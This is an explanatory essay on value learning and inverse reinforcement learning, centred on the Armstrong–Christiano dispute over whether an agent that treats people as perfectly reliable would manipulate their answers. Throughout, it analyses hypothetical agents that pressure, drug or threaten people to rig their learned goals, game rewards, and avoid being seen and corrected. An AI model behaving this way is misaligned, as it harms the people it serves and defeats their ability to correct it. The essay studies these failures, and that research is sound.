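# Value learning when the human is wrongly assumed to be perfectly reliable

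## How an agent infers values from what people say

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence in which a machine infers what people want from what they say and do, then acts on its estimate. The machine's designers give it a method for finding its goal instead of specifying the goal themselves. This method must include a human model, which is an assumption about how likely people are to say they want something when they do and when they don't. Real people misspeak, forget, flatter and give in to pressure, but the simplest human model ignores all of this and takes everything a person says about their own wants as true. In 2016, two AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Paul Christiano, disagreed over whether a machine with this model would have a reason to manipulate people. Their disagreement depends on details of the inference.

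### Why not write the goal down?

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much a human wants them. An agent (here, a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) needs one, and the obvious way to supply it is to write it, but people are bad at writing them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and with an example from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. If a robot vacuum cleaner is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, it can earn the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

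Newer systems exploit their instructions in the same way. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the failures into two overlapping kinds. In one, the written rule rewards the wrong thing, as with the vacuum cleaner. In the other, the rule is reasonable, but the agent finds a bug or an omission in its surroundings that lets it skip the task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) looks for similar behaviour in trained models already in use, and counts sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the well-documented examples. For other tasks, nobody knows exactly what rule to write. Abbeel and Ng give driving as an example in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A driver balances several aims at once and would struggle to state their exact weights, but she can demonstrate the balance she wants by driving.

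Inverse reinforcement learning formalises this inference. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent has a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well under it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent observes behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and found that, even then, a large set of reward functions usually fits it. For example, a reward function that scores every outcome at zero fits any behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise two other problems. An agent that simply adopted the reward function it inferred would want coffee for itself after watching people drink it in the morning. An agent that expects efficient behaviour also cannot account for teaching, because someone who shows a robot where the spare coffee is kept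 is making her own cup inefficiently.

Their remedy is the assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). It has two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward. That reward depends on a fixed parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. Both players see each other's actions. This gives the robot a reason to learn and the human a reason to teach, though nobody has programmed in either goal. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which tests the idea in a building game based on Minecraft, claims that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive because the assistant's score depends on the true reward function rather than the human's feedback. But it also notes that solving an assistance game requires a model that predicts how a person will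 respond. In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong objects to the usual human model, which assumes that the human knows her own values and that she acts on them either perfectly or with one particular kind of random error. He thinks both assumptions are false.

### Prior, human model, Bayes' rule

The inference has three parts. The prior is the agent's belief about which reward functions are likely before it has heard anything. The human model gives, for each candidate reward function, the probability of each thing the person might say or do. Bayes' rule then combines them:

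P(R | s) = P(s | R) × P(R) / P(s)

To infer a reward function R from a person's statement s, the agent multiplies the prior probability of each R by the probability that a person with that reward function would say s, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Ramachandran and Amir set the problem up in this form in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method returns a distribution over reward functions, which is useful when many of them fit the evidence. It can also allow for the person's mistakes, through a single parameter that expresses how confident the agent is in the person's ability to choose well.

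What an agent infers about a person's values depends heavily on its model of how she chooses. In a toy case from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person can make two items of stationery, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and θ is the weight she puts on paperclips, from 0 to 1. The robot begins with all values of θ equally likely, and she makes two staples. If the robot assumes that she makes one of each when θ is between a third and two thirds, and two of the same item otherwise, it infers that θ is below a third, and its average estimate is 1/6. If it assumes instead that she always makes whatever is worth most to her at that moment, it infers only that θ is below a half, and its average estimate is 1/4. The prior and the observed act are the same in both cases, but the robot makes different assumptions about what she would have done if her wants had been different. This is why *Corrigible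 Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that the robot's belief depends on the person's entire policy as well as on the action it saw.

A model of human behaviour is misspecified when it differs from how people actually behave. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone walks to a café for a drink, not knowing that it has already closed. An agent that assumes she knows the opening hours will conclude that she wanted a walk. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone will ever build a model with no misspecification, since a complete account of how people's preferences produce their behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science.

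### Reliability and the drug example

When the evidence is a plain statement, the agent's model of the human can be a single number, the reliability r, which is the chance that what a person says matches what they want. At r = 0.8, a person who wants something says so four times out of five, and a person who doesn't want it claims to want it one time in five.

An example from the 2016 dispute shows how this works. An agent can give a person a drug or withhold it. Giving the drug is worth +5 if the person likes it and −5 if not, while withholding it is worth 0. The agent starts out 40% confident that the person likes the drug, so giving it immediately has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, and the agent holds back. It then asks the person, who says "yes".

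The calculation is quickest in odds. Before the answer, the odds that the person likes the drug are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. A "yes" multiplies those odds by r/(1 − r), because a person who likes the drug says "yes" with probability r and a person who dislikes it says "yes" with probability 1 − r. At r = 0.8 the multiplier is 4, so the odds become 8 to 3, which is a probability of 8/11, or about 73%.

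| Assumed reliability r | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" | Expected worth of giving the drug after "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 40% | −1 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 31% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 73% | 14% | +2.27 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | +5 |

At r = 0.5 the answer is random and the agent learns nothing from it. At r = 0.6 a "yes" only makes the agent indifferent between giving and withholding. Above 0.6 a "yes" changes what the agent does, so it expects to gain 5 × (r − 0.6) by asking first, which is 1 at r = 0.8 and 2 at r = 1. This gain is the incentive to learn that the assistance game is supposed to produce, and it grows with how reliable the agent believes the answer to be.

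### Boltzmann rationality and its limit

A fixed r has an obvious weakness. People make more mistakes over things that hardly matter to them than over things that matter a great deal. The usual human model, Boltzmann rationality, allows for this by making better options more likely and letting the size of the difference count. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability of choosing option c as

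P(c | R) = exp(β · R(c)) / Σ exp(β · R(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ open to the person, and β sets how rational the person is. They treat statements as choices too. A sentence has no reward of its own, so they score it by the robot behaviour it describes.

In the drug example, "yes" describes giving the drug and "no" describes withholding it. A person who likes the drug chooses between +5 and 0, and a person who dislikes it chooses between −5 and 0. The gap is 5 in both cases, so the formula reduces to r = 1/(1 + exp(−5β)). A β of about 0.28 gives a reliability of 0.8, and a β of about 0.08 gives 0.6. Doubling the stakes while leaving β at 0.28 raises reliability to 0.94. Some systems combine the two ideas. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a 2017 model by Christiano and colleagues in which the person follows the Boltzmann formula 90%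 of the time and otherwise picks at random. With two options, a random pick is right half the time, so reliability under that model can never exceed 0.95, however high the stakes.

All these versions treat error as noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that a fixed β treats every departure from a person's real preferences as uniform random error, so it cannot represent systematic bias. For example, no value of β describes a patient who says "yes" to whatever a doctor proposes, even though her answers are perfectly predictable.

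As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, raising β from zero to infinity takes the model from random choice to choice that is always optimal. The perfectly reliable human is at the far end, where r is 1. Jeon and colleagues show that the probabilities become constraints there: a choice rules out some reward functions instead of just making them less likely. This happens nowhere else on the scale. Suppose the person says "yes" and later says "no", though what she wants hasn't changed. At r = 0.8, if the two answers are independent, they cancel and the belief returns to 40%. At r = 1, no person with a fixed want could have given both answers, so Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero, and the agent has no updated belief.

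Expecting perfection also wastes information. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal a robot expected its teacher to be and measured regret, the reward the robot lost by not knowing θ. Regret was lowest at intermediate settings. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that expects exact optimality can't distinguish between the many values of θ that would have produced the same path. The simulated teacher chose her path to be informative, so the loss was not due to carelessness on her part.

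### Wrong beliefs, bad actions and steering

Suppose the person's true reliability is 0.8 but the agent assumes it is 1. After a "yes", the agent is certain when it should be 73% confident. It gives the drug, which is still the right decision at 73%. After a "no", it withholds the drug, which is also right, so the false assumption leaves the person no worse off.

Now suppose the person says "yes" half the time regardless of what she wants, perhaps because she didn't follow the question. The right belief after a "yes" is still 40%, and giving the drug still has an expected worth of −1. The agent assumes r = 1, so it expects +5 and gives the drug, and this time its wrong inference leads to a bad action.

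Ramachandran and Amir distinguish reward loss, the distance between the inferred and the true reward function, from policy loss, the value lost by acting on the inferred one. They also show that an agent minimises expected policy loss by acting on the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by belief, as it does when it multiplies +5 and −5 by its probabilities. In another simulation, across 500 randomly drawn sets of reward parameters, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues scored the robot on its regret and on two measures of how far its inferred reward function was from the truth, and found relatively little correlation among the three. An agent can be very wrong about what someone wants and still do roughly the right thing, while a small error can lead it to the wrong action if it concerns the one point that decides the matter.

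A steering incentive is different, and it arises before the person has answered. Suppose the agent can either ask its question neutrally or first make a "yes" more likely, by wording the question slyly or secretly drugging the person. It has a steering incentive if it calculates that it does better by pushing the person towards the answer that is easiest to satisfy. At r = 1, the agent values the situation after a "yes" at 5 and the situation after a "no" at 0, but whether it calculates a gain from pushing for a "yes" depends on what it expects a pushed "yes" to reveal about the person. Armstrong and Christiano gave different answers about what it would expect.

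## The argument that a false model of the human invites manipulation

Armstrong thought that the agent would give full weight to a "yes" even if it had pushed the human into saying it, and would therefore push for one. The argument grew out of a puzzle about agents that are unsure of their goals. He named the puzzle "cake or death", after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard.

### Cake or death

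*Cake, or death!*, a blog post online by October 2012, describes an agent that doesn't know whether it is supposed to bake people cakes or kill them. It gives each goal a 50% chance of being right. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death scores 1 under the goal that values it. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which goal is right. Asking carries no penalty, and the agent will treat the answer as final.

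Whether the agent asks depends on which values it uses to score its later actions. A naive agent uses its current values, which give half a point to each cake and each death. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake one cake and score 0.5. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths and score 1.5. Asking therefore scores 1 on average. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths and score 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, concludes that such an agent will generally resist changes to its values, because it judges its future actions by values it will no longer hold when it takes them.

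Christiano described the same fault with a delivery robot, in an article on Arbital, a site for explanatory writing. The robot has to take an item to a user's home or office and is 60% confident that she wants it at home. It acts on whichever reward function best explains what it has seen so far, so a home delivery scores 1 and an office delivery scores 0. One route to her home passes the restaurant where she is eating lunch. If she sees the robot and wants the item at the office, she will say so, and the robot will obey. Under its current reward function, that correction would reduce its score from 1 to 0. Passing the restaurant therefore has an expected score of 0.6, while avoiding it scores 1, so the robot will accept a detour that lowers its score by up to 0.4 to stay out of her sight.

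The fix is to score each future action by the values the agent will have when it acts. An office delivery then counts as a success if the user has asked for one. Passing the restaurant is worth 1 and avoiding it is worth 0.6, so the robot would now make a detour to meet the user. The cake agent expects to score either 1 or 3 after asking, an average of 2, so it asks.

### When the agent can foresee the answer

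This repair doesn't help if the agent already knows what the programmer will say. Suppose it has worked out that the answer will be "cake". That prediction should settle the question, but the designers' rule changes the agent's values only when the programmer speaks. Armstrong calls this the sophisticated version of the problem. A commenter under *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* (2014) compares it to a child who knows his mother will forbid him a cookie if he asks. He doesn't consider it wrong to take one until she has said so, so he takes it without asking.

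| How the agent scores its later actions | Worth of asking | Worth of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| By its present values | 1 | 1.5 |
| By its later values, answer unknown | 2 | 1.5 |
| By its later values, sure of hearing "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |
| By its later values, sure of hearing "death" | 3 | 1.5 |

An honest question is worth 2 units of utility to this agent, while a question that is certain to produce the answer "death" is worth 3. If the agent can influence the programmer, it will give up as much as 1 unit to secure that answer. Armstrong makes the same point with the quantities reversed, where an agent able to make three cakes or one death would scheme to have someone confirm "cake" and would sacrifice some utility to do so. He adds that the sacrifice could include very painful effects on humanity.

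He later described the same problem using the delivery robot, in a discussion with Christiano. Suppose the trip to the office uses more energy, which lowers its value by 0.2, and the robot's designers have defined "home is right" as "the user says 'home' when asked". Asking her honestly has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. If the robot can make her say "home", it gets a value of 1.

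The agent can get the answer it wants without lying. Armstrong's 2015 paper suggests that it could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, use ambiguous words or ask leading questions. In more extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers. *Cake or Death toy model for corrigibility* (2016) describes a world with 100 people who will answer "cake" and one who will answer "death". The agent decides whom to ask, and before asking, it also creates the next 1,000 people, in any mix of the two types. It can therefore get the answer it prefers even if everyone answers sincerely.

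Armstrong's diagnosis is that these agents break a rule that coherent reasoners obey about ordinary facts. The rule is conservation of expected evidence: a reasoner cannot expect an observation to move its belief in a direction it has chosen. An honest question about cake obeys it. The answer will move the agent's belief from 50% to either 100% or 0%, but the average of the two is still 50%. An agent that knows it will hear "cake" breaks the rule, since it can raise its belief to 100% by asking and leave it at 50% by staying silent. Armstrong wanted value-learning agents to satisfy an equivalent condition, which he called conservation of expected ethics:

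E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u))

Here C(u) means that u is the correct goal, and a is any action, including doing nothing. This condition is too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will learn which is easier to make before it acts. While it gives each goal a 50% chance of being correct, it plans to make three of the easier thing, for an expected score of 1.5. Then a reliable source tells it that the harder goal is the correct one. The agent doesn't yet know which goal is harder, so its belief in cake stays at 50% and the condition holds. But its expected score falls to 1, so it would rather not have been told. Armstrong's stronger condition requires the equation to hold given any fact. He admitted that it wasn't clear how to design an agent that meets this condition, and later work developed a formal theory of when an agent can rig its own learning.

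### The 2016 post

Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that an assistance game does not avoid these problems, even though what the human wants is fixed before the game begins and the robot seems only to have to learn it. He thought the assistance game was a decent step forward, but a smaller one than its inventors believed.

Armstrong first argues that the human model is underspecified, because the game's definition doesn't settle how a person's behaviour departs from her reward function. He grants that a broad enough prior will include a correct account of human irrationality, but the agent still wouldn't know which account is correct. Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher, replied that even unlimited data might not be enough to identify it. For example, people who like apples would behave identically to people who dislike apples but irrationally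 act as though they like them.

In *Learning values versus learning knowledge* (2016), published the day before, Armstrong explained why gaps of this kind worried him. He argued that an AI that only has to understand people will learn quite accurately what they mean by "chocolate bar", because accuracy is all it needs from the concept. If its designers instead tell it to make chocolate bars and leave the definition incomplete, it has a reason to complete the definition in whatever way makes the bars easiest to produce. It might count any collection of more than one atom as a chocolate bar, while keeping a separate concept for what people mean by the term. A commenter objected that Armstrong had rigged the example to fail, since a sensible design would let the AI's goals draw on everything it knows. Armstrong replied that designers have to write the goals before the AI understands what the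 words mean, and that nobody had shown how to connect the goals to that understanding afterwards.

The second step is to suppose that the agent models the human as perfectly rational, free of error and bias. The third is to suppose that it can predict and influence what she does. It can then force her to confirm, in speech or action, that some particularly easy-to-maximise reward function is the correct one. Because it models her as never wrong, it accepts the confirmation.

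In the drug example, asking neutrally is worth 2 to an agent that assumes r = 1. If the agent can guarantee a "yes", and a "yes" always means that the person likes the drug, asking is worth 5, so steering her answer is worth an extra 3.

In the discussion below the post, Armstrong gives the example of someone who points a gun at a person and orders her to report that she is maximally happy. An agent with a sensible model of humans would conclude that she is lying, while an agent that assumes people are always rational would conclude that she really likes being threatened in this way. Armstrong insists that the second agent is still a proper Bayesian. It assumes rationality and looks for a reward function that fits, and it will always find one, though the function may be absurdly complicated. Often it will be a compound function that rewards different things depending on whether the threat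 or the drug is present.

The agent would not regard any of this as manipulation, because it believes that people are perfectly reliable. Armstrong concedes that if they were, nobody could influence what they say about their wants, but he claims that the agent's behaviour would look like manipulation to anyone with a better human model. In *Heroin model*, a follow-up from later that month, he describes an agent that behaves worse as it gets better at predicting people. The discussion there gives an extreme example. Once a person is on heroin, the agent asks whether her true reward function is r and promises more heroin for a "yes". If the agent assumes that she is rational, and the offer is only short-term, it can conclude that her reward function is r, whatever r is.

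### Why more human models might not help

No serious designer would give an agent only the assumption that people are perfectly rational. The agent would probably have many models of humans and shift its confidence among them with the evidence. Armstrong thinks it would still have the same incentive to manipulate people, because the evidence for choosing between models also comes from their behaviour, which the agent can influence. Suppose it is undecided between a model on which people mean what they say and a model on which they give in to pressure. Under the first, a forced "yes" makes its task easy. It therefore gains from anything that makes the first model look right, such as getting people to insist that nobody is pressing them.

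Armstrong thinks that defining the important words in advance doesn't solve this either if the definitions are only partial. Designers might tell the agent to discount biases and aliefs, a philosophical term for gut-level attitudes that conflict with a person's beliefs, such as fear on a glass floor she knows is safe. But someone still has to decide which of her reactions count as biases or aliefs. Suppose a person refuses a drug, receives it anyway and then asks for more. The agent could call her refusal a bias towards what she is used to, or call her fear of the needle an alief, and treat the later request as her real preference. Or it could blame the request on the drug and treat the refusal as her real preference. Armstrong expects the agent to interpret these terms in whatever way makes the easy reward function the correct one, just as it did with "chocolate bar".

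He had run into the same difficulty in 2014. A comment under *Proper value learning through indifference* considers an agent that counts something as bad if and only if a human says it is bad. The agent could prevent something from becoming bad by killing everyone who might object to it. The natural correction is to count only what people would say freely, without pressure or manipulation, but then the designers have to define "freely", "pressure" and "manipulation".

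The post's title comes from a broader conclusion that doesn't depend on manipulation. Armstrong thinks that deciding which of a person's reactions express her values is partly moral philosophy. The agent would have to do this well and as a human would, and keep doing so in a world unlike any people now know. But nobody can define what "as a human would" means.

### What the argument needs

The post explicitly assumes that the agent treats people as perfectly rational, or can make itself do so, and that it can predict and influence what they do. The argument also relies on several premises that the post leaves wholly or partly unstated.

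1. The agent acts while it is still learning. If it learned everything from people it couldn't affect, and acted only afterwards, it would have no answers to steer.
2. It scores its plans by the reward function it will have inferred by the end. An agent that used its present one would have the naive problem and would avoid questions.
3. Its assumption of rationality covers people whom it has itself threatened, tricked or drugged. A model on which people are reliable only when left alone would not let it profit from a forced "yes".
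4. Some reward functions are easier to satisfy than others, and the agent can compare scores between them. *Cake, or death!* stipulates this by making one cake count for exactly as much as one death.
5. Where the agent has several human models, it can influence the evidence that decides between them.
6. The gain from steering exceeds its cost, and nothing the agent has learned counts against steering as such. Christiano's delivery article points out that a user would certainly say "no" if someone asked her whether the robot should avoid her, and that a robot could learn preferences of this kind too.
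7. Predicting an answer does not already change what the agent believes about the person's wants. In the drug example, it is sure that she will say "yes" once it has pushed her, it is still only 40% confident that she likes the drug, and it expects to be fully confident as soon as she has spoken. Christiano replied that no coherent Bayesian agent could hold all three of these beliefs at once.

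## The argument that a false model alone does not

Christiano replied in the discussion under Armstrong's 2016 post. Suppose an agent models people as perfectly reliable, so it assumes that anyone who says they like death really does, and suppose it could easily cause a person to say so. If the words change the agent's belief about what that person wants, it has failed to recognise that its own action produced them. But if it doesn't recognise that its actions can produce those words, it has no reason to act in order to produce them. Christiano saw no case in between, "even if the model is completely misspecified", and wrote that he could not construct a Bayesian agent that manipulated people in this way.

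He expected an agent with a bad model of people to perform badly, and he did not claim that it would be safe. He argued that it would not plan to extract convenient answers.

### Two readings of "perfectly reliable"

Some of the disagreement arises because "people are perfectly reliable" is ambiguous. It can be an instruction to accept whatever a person says about her wants. Christiano thought that an agent built this way had abandoned the Bayesian approach for an ad hoc rule for drawing conclusions from speech. The phrase can also describe how speech is produced, with the person's wants already fixed and her words always matching them. On this reading, nobody can influence what she says, because her words would then no longer match her wants.

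The same argument applies to a thermometer. Someone who trusts it completely has no reason to hold a match under it to make the room warm. If he expects the match to raise the reading, he has to either believe the match will heat the room or stop trusting the reading. Armstrong's agent is like someone who expects the match to raise the reading, knows it won't heat the room, and plans to believe the reading anyway.

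### Looking for a case in between

Christiano gave no numbers, but we can take them from the drug example, which has a 40% prior and stakes of +5 and −5. At r = 1, a neutral question is worth 2, while a guaranteed "yes" is worth 5 under Armstrong's argument.

To estimate the value of pushing a person to answer, the agent has to predict how the answer will depend on whether the person likes the drug. Suppose it predicts that a person who likes the drug will always say "yes" when pushed, and that a person who dislikes it will give in and say "yes" with probability q. The expected value of giving the drug after every "yes" is then 0.4 × 5 − q × 0.6 × 5, or 2 − 3q. This is negative when q is above two thirds, so the agent withholds the drug whatever the person says.

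| Chance that a person who dislikes the drug gives in (q) | Predicted chance of "yes" | Belief after "yes" | Worth of a pushed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 100% | 2 |
| 1/3 | 60% | 67% | 1 |
| 2/3 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 100% | 40% | 0 |

The agent that assumes perfect reliability is in the top row. It expects the push to have no effect, so the pushed question is worth the same 2 as the neutral one, and it won't give up any value to push. As the agent becomes more realistic about its influence, it learns less from each "yes" and the pushed question loses value. To get the 5, the agent would have to combine the 100% chance of a "yes" in the bottom row with the 100% belief in the top row.

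Jessica Taylor introduced the drug example in the same discussion to make this point, using heroin as the drug. In her version, the agent first decides whether to give the person the drug. The person then says whether she likes it, and the agent expects her to be right 80% of the time whether or not it gave her the drug. It withholds the drug because it thinks she probably doesn't like it and expects to learn just as much either way. It also predicts, wrongly, that she would probably still say "no" after receiving it (a 56% chance on Taylor's figures).

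Taylor accepted that if the agent had somehow already got the person to like heroin, it would conclude that she really wanted it. But the agent couldn't have planned on that, since it didn't expect the drug to change her answer.

### Why the answers cancel

Behind these examples is conservation of expected evidence, the rule that Armstrong's cake-or-death agent breaks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, illustrates it with Spee, a confessor to people accused of witchcraft. If an accused woman fled, her flight proved her guilt. If she stayed, that proved it too, because the devil must have held her there. But a belief that would rise whatever happened should already have been higher. For a hypothesis H and a possible observation E,

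P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The right-hand side is the average of the two beliefs the reasoner might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is, and it must equal the reasoner's current belief. A shorter reference entry, also titled *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, points out that the rule covers the size of the changes as well as their direction, so a small chance of a large rise balances a large chance of a small fall. At r = 1, the agent in the drug example expects a 40% chance that its belief will rise by 60 points and a 60% chance that it will fall by 40, so the expected change is zero.

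The same cancellation applies to the value of an action. Let a be what the agent does, s the person's answer, and R a candidate reward function, with R(a) the worth of the action if R is correct. Assume that the agent will do a whatever she says. Before it hears her answer, the value it expects to assign to a afterwards is

Σₛ P(s | a) × Σ_R P(R | s, a) × R(a)

Bayes' rule gives P(R | s, a) as P(s | R, a) × P(R) / P(s | a). When this goes into the formula, P(s | a) cancels, which leaves

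Σ_R P(R) × R(a) × Σₛ P(s | R, a)

The person gives exactly one answer, so for each R the probabilities of her possible answers add up to 1. Replacing the last sum with 1 leaves Σ_R P(R) × R(a), the worth of the action under the prior. The human model appears only in that last sum, so it drops out whether it is true or false.

In the drug example, giving the drug is worth −1 under the prior. At r = 0.8, the agent expects a "yes" 44% of the time, after which giving the drug would be worth 2.27, and a "no" 56% of the time, after which it would be worth −3.57. The average is −1. At r = 1, the agent expects a "yes" 40% of the time, after which giving the drug would be worth 5, and a "no" 60% of the time, after which it would be worth −5. The average is again −1.

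A real agent would usually let its action depend on the answer, for example by giving the drug only after a "yes". The algebra still works if a stands for this whole plan, although the plan's value under each R now depends on how well the answers guide the agent. The plan's score is its expected value under each reward function, averaged over the prior. A "yes" adds nothing to this score by itself. If the agent expects a push to produce a "yes" from someone who dislikes the drug, it also expects to give her the drug and lose 5.

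Armstrong objected in the discussion that conservation of expected evidence isn't enough to make an agent behave well. An agent could force a person to answer at random without changing its own average belief, even though the answer would be worthless. This is a good objection to a rule that would accept the random answer as final. But an agent that reasons from a single model gains nothing by forcing a random answer. If it knows the answer is random, it learns nothing from it, so the question is worth 0. If it still thinks the person is perfectly reliable, it expects its interference to make no difference.

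The calculation also applies to the cake-or-death agent that would rather not be told that the harder goal is correct. If its prior is even and the goals are fixed, it expects either answer with equal probability. It would score 1 after hearing that the harder goal is correct and 3 after hearing that the easier one is. Its expected score is therefore 2 with the answer and 1.5 without it, so it has no reason to avoid the source.

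### The two exceptions

The derivation assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and that its prior over reward functions doesn't depend on its actions. Christiano named the failure of either condition as an exception. The derivation also requires P(s | a) to cancel, which happens only if the agent predicts answers with the same model it uses to interpret them. A two-model agent, which uses a different model for each, doesn't meet this condition.

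Christiano's first exception is an agent whose designers write the update rule directly instead of deriving it from a model of how answers arise. One example is the cake-or-death agent. Another is a robot that Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, described in 2020 in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly research digest. The robot's rule is to infer that Alice likes whichever fruit she eats. It finds apples easier to grasp than bananas because they are rigid, so it learns to throw away the bananas. Alice then eats an apple, and the robot infers that she likes apples. She does prefer them, but the robot would have done the same if she had preferred bananas.

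Christiano didn't think anyone would build such an agent. He thought the natural design was a causal model in which a person's wants cause her words. Armstrong's delivery robot, by contrast, needed its designers to specify exactly what counts as the user saying "home". Shah was less confident, and wrote that the apple problem could arise in most reward-learning systems of the time if their optimisers were powerful enough. If he was right, Christiano's first exception covered much of what researchers were building.

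The second exception is a model in which the agent's actions can change what the person wants. In the drug example, suppose the agent believes that a week of the drug would make anyone like it, and that a liking created this way counts. The agent can then raise the probability that she likes the drug from 40% to 100%. This doesn't violate conservation of expected evidence, because the agent expects to change the fact as well as its belief about it.

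To rule this out, Christiano required that the agent's actions not affect the person's values, for example because those values are fixed before the agent first acts. He said that people usually assume this. Armstrong replied that this condition is hard to arrange and most value-learning proposals violate it. He and his colleagues later showed, in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), that an agent cannot rig a learning process that works by learning facts about its environment.

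Armstrong also said that he hadn't seen a decent Bayesian approach to value learning. Christiano partly agreed, because he thought it very difficult to specify how observations relate to preferences. But he considered this a different and more direct criticism. The criticism is that designers may be unable to write an adequate model of the human, whereas Armstrong had argued in his post that an inadequate model would give the agent a motive to manipulate.

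### Optimal policies in an assistance game

The argument resumed in 2020 under another post by Armstrong, *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* He considered an assistance game with the usual human model, in which people know what they want and err only at random. He claimed that under this model, the best policy could be to drug a person with heroin.

Shah answered that this depends on what "best policy" means. He agreed that if one component infers rewards by a fixed rule and another acts to score highly on those rewards, the acting component will rig the inference. In an assistance game, however, the designers write down a game that contains their human model, including its errors, find the policy that scores best in that game, and then use that policy in the real world. Within the game there is one true reward function, which the agent doesn't know. An optimal policy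 has to treat it as an unknown fact and obey conservation of expected evidence. A policy that rigged the learning could not do this, so it could not be optimal.

Shah did not think this would protect the person from heroin. The agent might give her some to find out whether she likes it, hear her ask for more and conclude that she loves it. It would then give her as much as it could. But it would not give her the first dose in order to make its task easier by getting her to ask for more.

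For this person the outcome may be as bad as the one Armstrong feared, but the two agents would behave differently elsewhere. An agent that rigs its learning looks for questions on which people are easy to corrupt, and gets better at finding them as its predictions improve. Shah's agent looks for questions whose answers it expects to be informative. If its model is wrong about heroin, it will also corrupt the person, but it has no reason to seek out questions where that would happen.

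Armstrong replied that the agent would give her heroin as a test only if it couldn't already predict the result. If it could, it would reason that she would ask for more, that the request would show she liked heroin, and that heroin was therefore an efficient way to satisfy her. His follow-up, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, develops this reply and argues that a fixed reward function can itself be a compound one that makes drugging her look correct. He later added a note saying that he seemed to have misunderstood Shah's point.

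In the comments there, Shah further limited his claim to say that an agent with an optimal policy for some assistance game won't rig its learning relative to that game's prior. He didn't claim that an assistance game automatically makes an agent safe. A bad prior or a bad human model can still cause serious harm in other ways. Armstrong agreed that rigging is impossible if the prior and the updating concern things the agent can't influence, but warned that many designs only appear to meet this condition. For example, the cake-or-death agent seems to have a prior and an update rule, but it can still rig the result.

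By this point they no longer disagreed about the theorem, but the theorem is about optimal policies, and a trained system may only approximate one. It also applies only to situations the game includes. Shah gave the example of an agent designed for a game in which a person's wants can't change partway through, but used in a world where they can. He said the agent's behaviour would be unclear because it would depend on how the policy generalised to situations the game had excluded.

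### When an agent thinks pressure makes people candid

The next example is not from either side of the dispute. It uses the drug figures to test how much the argument rules out.

Hearing the person's answer before deciding about the drug gains the agent 1 at r = 0.8 and 2 at r = 1. The philosopher Brian Skyrms gives a general proof that an agent never expects to do worse by seeing free evidence before it chooses, because making the best choice for each possible result is worth at least as much, on average, as making the best single choice for all of them. The agent in this example values learning, but Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, cautions that other AI agents might not, and that those that do might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

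Now suppose the agent falsely believes that people are 80% reliable when relaxed and perfectly reliable under pressure. It calculates that pressure raises the value of the person's answer from 1 to 2, so it will accept any loss below 1 to apply pressure. For example, it will frighten the person if doing so means a loss of 0.5.

Neither of Christiano's exceptions applies here. The agent uses one model, updates by Bayes' rule and treats what she wants as fixed. It is trying to get a more informative answer, whether that is "yes" or "no". It expects pressure to lower the chance of a "yes", the convenient answer, from 44% to 40%.

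The result can still be bad. Suppose the agent's 40% is accurate for the people it meets, but everyone under pressure says "yes". The agent then gives the drug to all of them, which is worth −1 on average before subtracting anything for the pressure itself. If people are 80% reliable when relaxed, asking them without pressure would have been worth +1.

A small change makes the agent's behaviour look even more like steering. Suppose it believes that people who dislike the drug always say so, while half of those who like it are too embarrassed to admit it. A relaxed question is worth 1. If the agent thinks that pressing for a "yes" would move only the embarrassed people, a pressed question is worth 2, so it will press for a "yes". The person under pressure would find this hard to tell apart from what Armstrong described. But if the agent believed that people who like the drug always say so,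 and that half of those who dislike it say "yes" out of politeness, it would gain 1.5 by pressing for a "no". The agent pushes in whichever direction it thinks will correct people's mistakes, even when that leads to the answer that is worth less to it.

An agent that believes people are perfectly reliable in all conditions has no such motive, because it doesn't think pressure could make them more candid. The motive comes from a false belief about how people's reliability varies with how they are treated. Christiano's argument therefore rules out a steering incentive in a single-model agent, but not other reasons to interfere with people.

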